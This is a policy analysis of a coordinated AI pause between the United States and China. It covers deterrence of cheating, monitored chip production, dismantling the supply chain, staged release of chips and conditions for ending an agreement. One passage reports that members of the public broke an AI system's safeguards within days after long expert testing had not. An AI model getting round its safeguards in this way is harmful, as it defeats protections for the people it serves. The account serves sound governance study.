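| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. A two-month delay between discovering a violation and responding would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the agreement also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and last until month 25.5.

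Under Gan's assumptions, cheating is a bad bet if monitoring has even a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret programme in time. A government that feared losing everything would probably want a much higher chance of detection, which would make the agreement harder to pay for.

In Gan's analysis, a follower catches up sooner when the rivals are more alike. On the first day of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would need 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A would make the rivals more alike by making research public and allowing China to catch up on compute. Davidson also worries that, if the deal failed, this would leave China in a much better position to win the race that followed.

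For rivals of equal capability, Gan measures how long a secret programme would need to gain a decisive lead. If that lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, cooperation lasts until month

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) ÷ (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

where γ is again the research elasticity times the monthly growth rate of compute. Gan's growth rate is much higher than the one Plan A intends for the years of its pause, so the formula is worth solving for other rates too.

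| Yearly growth of compute | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan) | 12 |
| 2.2 times (shared example) | 20 |
| 2.0 times (Plan A's pause, highest rate) | 22 |
| 1.6 times (Plan A's pause, middle rate) | 32 |
| 1.3 times (Plan A's pause, lowest rate) | 60 |

Only the lowest rate of compute growth in Plan A would let an agreement last through the plan's five-year pause. If compute did not grow at all, the time to respond would stay at 12 months indefinitely, which supports Davidson's freeze. However, Gan's scale ends at roughly the level of AI where Plan A's pause begins, so these dates are at best a rough guide to that plan.

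They also depend on what counts as winning. Gan assumes a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in his example, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6. The clock matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

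The threatened response to cheating is also more credible in Gan's model than in Plan A. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a violation resumes AI development, which is worth 1.0 to it, compared with 0.6 for continuing to wait. Under Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, it would have to sacrifice its own data centres. But even the threat to resume development can fail if a race is dangerous enough. With the risks from Gan's main scenario (2.3 percent if both countries pause for 36 months and 80 percent if they race), the leader at first prefers to let the follower win. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

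## Rules for the factories and for releasing chips when a pause ends

Under Plan A or a hardware freeze, governments would need rules for what the factories may make and how soon developers may use the chips once the pause ends. The most detailed draft of such rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft would let chip production continue under inspection.

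### Monitored production

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's proposal as a full treaty text, with the United States and China in charge. They limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
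- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model. For models that existed before the agreement, the limit on further training is 10^23.

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was close to the frontier in 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, so somebody with a small undeclared cluster could not easily break it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. Large data centres would always have far more compute than legal training requires, so enforcing the limit would depend on inspectors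 and not on a shortage of chips.

Inspectors would track new accelerators from the processor and memory fabs through packaging, testing and assembly until they were installed at a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Member countries could generally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips last only a few years, but a country that had its own fabs when it left the agreement could keep making new ones for much longer.

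This kind of inspection has precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing large vehicles and X-raying some of them. Chips are harder to identify from the outside, so inspectors would need more access. Astral Codex Ten compares inspected chip production to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. This suggests inspections need not make a product expensive, although a pill factory has fewer trade secrets to protect than a fab.

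If Anyone Builds It explains in its notes on the treaty why MIRI would not simply ban chip production. New chips could do a lot of useful work unrelated to developing stronger AI, and the supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor. The right to make and own chips would also give countries a reason to join the treaty.

This choice allows a large hardware overhang. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly if it already had the chips, whereas rebuilding a dismantled supply chain might take a decade or more. They therefore let the United States and China cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, has no such cap.

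In a short pause, a cap that allowed only replacement chips would be close to a ban. If every chip lasts five years and the stock had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, chips reaching that age would make up only about 2 percent of the stock at the start of the pause in the first year and 5 percent in the second. Replacing them would take about 3 percent of the factories' output in the first year and 6 or 7 percent in the second. Most accelerator lines would have to stand idle or convert, even though production would still be legal.

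The earlier draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. In the shared example, freezing chip designs alone would lower the stock at restart only from 4.84 to about 3.7, so this restriction would remove much less of the overhang than a production cap.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose production quotas as part of a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would also license chips and track who buys them. A quota fixed at the first day's rate would produce the flat-production case, with a stock of 2.58 at restart.

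Monitored chip production is safest while existing models cannot do much AI research themselves. Once they can, every additional chip could run more automated AI researchers during the pause. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control running models as well as training them, which would take more intrusive inspections.

### Banning production or dismantling the supply chain

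If governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling, MIRI's fallback is to ban the production of all new AI chips. Smugglers would have fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose whatever the banned chips could have done in permitted uses. Inspection would be simpler, though inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they were closed or making other products.

In the shared example, a ban would keep the stock at or below 1.37, at the cost of idling the accelerator lines.

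The AI researcher David Krueger went further in 2026, proposing to dismantle the supply chain. Governments would get rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that countries could check. The effort might extend to the makers of lithography machines and the North Carolina mines that supply the industry with very pure quartz. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over chips that officials had not found.

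Krueger argues that governments will face worse choices if they wait too long. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, they may turn to mass surveillance, and if a disaster catches them unprepared, they may bomb data centres. Delay would also make his plan less effective, because more chips would be in circulation and officials would inevitably miss some.

At $25,000 for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the buyouts would cost governments $500 billion for the chips alone. This probably overestimates the cost of those chips, because newer chips provide the same compute for less money. But cumulative sales may be two or three times as large by the end of 2026. Owners of fabs and chip design companies would also expect compensation for lost profits.

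The effect on ordinary electronics depends on how much governments dismantle. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI if hardware went back about a decade, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. Phones did work well on the chips of ten years ago, but TSMC makes today's phone and laptop processors on the same lines as accelerators, and older fabs could not suddenly add chips for a billion phones a year to their existing work. One reader asked Krueger whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phone production to continue while also suggesting that mines might close. Another objected that hospitals, banks and scientists also depend on computing, and that enforcing such a ban worldwide would require the surveillance Krueger wants to avoid.

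Krueger expects that governments would need to watch only people who had worked in the industry. That could still be a large group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, although the researchers who matter most may number only a few thousand.

One Plan A author thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 accelerators would have little strategic value in a world with many more of them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that it could not keep pace with the open projects. After dismantling, those 100,000 chips might be the largest collection in the world. If negotiations over a restart lasted years, the secret project could keep improving its algorithms until it was close to superintelligence.

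A supporter of dismantling replied that most accelerators break after about five years, and a secret project could not buy replacements. Governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would also be quick to act against anyone they caught. According to If Anyone Builds It, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. To hide 100,000 chips, a country would therefore have to scatter them across perhaps a hundred sites, which would make them much less useful for a single large training run.

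Dismantling the factories is also poorly suited to a two-year pause. It leaves almost no overhang, but only because developers would have to wait many years for new chips. It makes more sense for governments that want to stop AI indefinitely.

### Releasing chips in stages

If production continues during the pause, governments can avoid a sudden jump in usable compute by releasing the chips gradually. Suppose they hold usable compute at its pre-pause level, set to 1, until the restart, and then let it grow by a factor of 2.2 each year, as it did before the pause. The backlog is the total stock minus the part that developers may use.

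If production has also grown 2.2 times a year throughout, the stock at restart is 4.84. After t more years:

usable compute = 2.2^t

total stock = 4.84 × 2.2^t

Developers are always two years behind the factories. The total is always 4.84 times the usable part, so the backlog never clears. It grows from 3.84 times the amount usable at restart to 8.45 times that same amount a year later.

To clear the backlog, governments have to release compute faster than the factories add to it. If usable compute grows 3 times a year, it catches up with the stock when:

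3^t = 4.84 × 2.2^t

(3 ÷ 2.2)^t = 4.84

t = ln 4.84 ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2.2) = 1.577 ÷ 0.310 = 5.1 years

If production instead stays flat at 0.79 a year, both during the pause and afterwards, the stock at restart is 2.58. Release at 2.2 times a year then clears the backlog when:

2.2^t = 2.58 + 0.79t

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trial and error gives about 1.75 years, where the left side is 3.97 and the right side is 3.96.

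The table gives the time needed at other rates. It also gives the length of Gan's takeoff after the restart, with growing production and a research elasticity of 0.5. As before, the takeoff would last 18 months without a pause, and the company's research compute grows at the same rate as usable compute.

| Yearly growth of usable compute | Years to clear backlog, growing production | Years to clear backlog, flat production | Months of takeoff, growing production |
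|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | never | 1.75 | 18 |
| 2.5 times | 12.3 | 1.43 | 17.3 |
| 3 times | 5.1 | 1.13 | 16.5 |
| 4 times | 2.6 | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| Everything at once | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

Even a fairly fast release preserves most of the takeoff's original length. If governments released chips at a rate that let compute grow 4 times a year, safety researchers would have almost six months more than if governments released all the chips on the first day. The starting level of compute matters most, because developers who begin with 4.84 times as much are faster from the start.

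The flat case depends on production staying flat after the pause. If the factories instead resume their old growth rate, starting from 0.79 a year, they add as much compute as governments release when they let usable compute grow 2.2 times a year. The backlog then stays at 1.58 indefinitely, but its share of all compute falls to about a quarter after two years and an eighth after three.

If the factories had closed, a release schedule would hardly matter. With a stock of 1.24 at restart, release at 2.2 times a year would clear the backlog in a little over three months. After that, factory output would limit developers' supply of new chips more than the schedule would.

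The more software improves during the pause, the less compute developers need to regain their old effective compute. If it improves 2.25-fold, as in the earlier example, governments would have to start developers at 1 ÷ 2.25 = 0.44 of their old compute to return them to the same effective level. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that expert panels regularly revise compute limits, lowering them when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Panels could adjust a release schedule in the same way, though they would need reliable tests of what models can do.

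Governments also have to decide what to limit as they release the chips. They could gradually raise the limit on the size of a training run. If the limit tripled each year, going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would take about 4.2 years. But unless other rules prevented it, a company could still use the whole backlog for thousands of smaller experiments or to run AI researchers. Limiting the share of chips that each company may use for AI research would control the speed of progress more directly. Gan's replay works on the same principle, because the company uses only a small part of its larger stock for capability research.

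Governments could adapt powers in MIRI's draft to control the release of chips when a pause ends. The draft lets inspectors require operators to switch chips off, slow them down or restrict the connections between them. Scher and colleagues intend these powers for cases where inspectors cannot otherwise verify what the chips are doing, but governments could lift such restrictions one site at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors could seal stored accelerators in a similar way.

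### Conditions for lifting the limits

A schedule based only on dates would release chips whether or not AI had become safer to develop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for better conditions in past agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None specified what had to be achieved before the agreement could end. They mostly described how a country could leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for instance, had a 15-year term, a possible five-year extension and a right to withdraw with six months' notice.

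Finke then graded seven approaches to relaxing an AI agreement. A condition for relaxing the agreement is accurate if it tracks whether the risks have fallen, and verifiable if countries can agree on whether it has been met. The table adds a description of how each approach could apply to chips.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | How it could govern the release of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Chips stay restricted until all parties agree |
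| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Release begins on a known date |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | A country releases its own chips when it leaves |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | An incident delays the next release |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | The project receives the chips first |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Each release requires evidence of better safety |
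| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | Experts design the schedule during the pause |

The most natural condition for a staged release is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Governments could demand more evidence before each larger release, but preparedness is difficult to measure. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a government that had released chips after the first test would have relied on a result that did not hold up.

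A fixed date is easy to check, but Finke warns that developers who are confident an agreement will expire can spend the final period preparing to expand. For chips, this would mean ordering accelerators and building data centres shortly before the date. A production cap would limit this preparation, and releasing chips gradually would reduce the reward for it.

A serious accident after one release of chips would be a good reason to postpone the next. A lack of incidents is less useful for deciding to go ahead, because years without accidents on old models are weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe. If releases depended on a clean record, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose to block them.

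Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

The length of this agreement would make the factory rules much more important. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.2 times a year, it would reach about 52 times its starting size after five years and 249 times after seven. With flat production, it would reach only 4.9 and 6.5 times. If the release rules let the stock in use triple each year, every year of growing production during the pause would add about two and a half years to the time needed to clear the backlog, so a five-year pause would leave nearly 13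 years of staged release. Few governments would keep to such a schedule, so for a pause of that length a production cap is more realistic than staged release alone.

In proposing four months' notice, Finke also assumes that a rival outside the agreement would still have to build a data centre, which has taken as little as four months. A member country that withdrew with its stockpiled chips already installed could resume AI development almost immediately. Scher and colleagues would instead require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over. If the country cooperated, this would remove its part of the overhang.

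### Who decides

MIRI's two drafts give the decision to different bodies. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China form an executive council and must both agree to every major change. Either can veto a decision by the agreement's technical staff. The earlier version has a council of 15 countries, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. This council can change the training limits by a majority of those voting. Its quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough.

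Giving each of two countries a veto makes it hard for one side to rush a release, but either could also block a safe release, perhaps to gain something in a trade dispute. Majority voting avoids this deadlock, but the majority could release chips against the wishes of the countries that own most of them, or keep the chips locked and lead those countries to leave the agreement.

MIRI's agreement has no end date, so its limits stay in place if the parties disagree. Under Finke's proposal, the limits end unless the parties agree to continue them. This would give a country with a large stock of unused chips a reason to reject reasonable conditions and wait for the agreement to expire.

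One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A objects that it relies on the Chinese and American leaders to bargain with and threaten each other, and has no procedure for settling disagreements. Countries might hesitate to sign a deal if a failed negotiation could lead to the destruction of their data centres. Agreeing in advance on a schedule for releasing chips would leave fewer decisions to negotiation, though leaders would still have to judge whether safety conditions had been met.

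Making a release easier to stop than to start would help. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical staff can change training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Governments could use the same procedure to suspend a release after an accident, and could require full agreement before the next increase.

Taiwan and South Korea would have no vote on a two-country council, although their factories would bear much of the cost. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. South Korea could join formally. The council could invite either to its discussions, but they still would not decide when their factories reopened.

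### Pressure to release everything at once

AI companies would want the chips as soon as the pause ended. A staged release would deliberately create another shortage, after the one CNAS described in 2026. Customers would wait for compute while finished accelerators sat unused.

The owners would also lose money. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, an unused accelerator would be worth about 27 percent of its original price after five years, and it might be near the end of its working life. Companies with large stockpiles would have the money and the motive to lobby for a faster schedule. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition on further development, whether or not the risks have fallen.

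Governments could relieve much of this pressure by letting the chips run existing models during the release and restricting only their use for research. Owners would earn revenue and customers would get more service. But because the chips would already be installed, powered and connected, a company or government that broke the rules could switch them to research within days. Storing the chips in sealed warehouses would give inspectors more warning, but it would also make the owners more impatient.

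Competition between countries is harder to relieve. If either the United States or China suspected the other of releasing its chips early, it would want to release its own. MIRI's draft requires countries to update a register of their large clusters at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Neither rule would reveal a change in how a chip was used, so both governments would also need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which chips run only with continuing approval from several countries. If governments could grant that approval separately for each group of chips, neither country could release its backlog alone.
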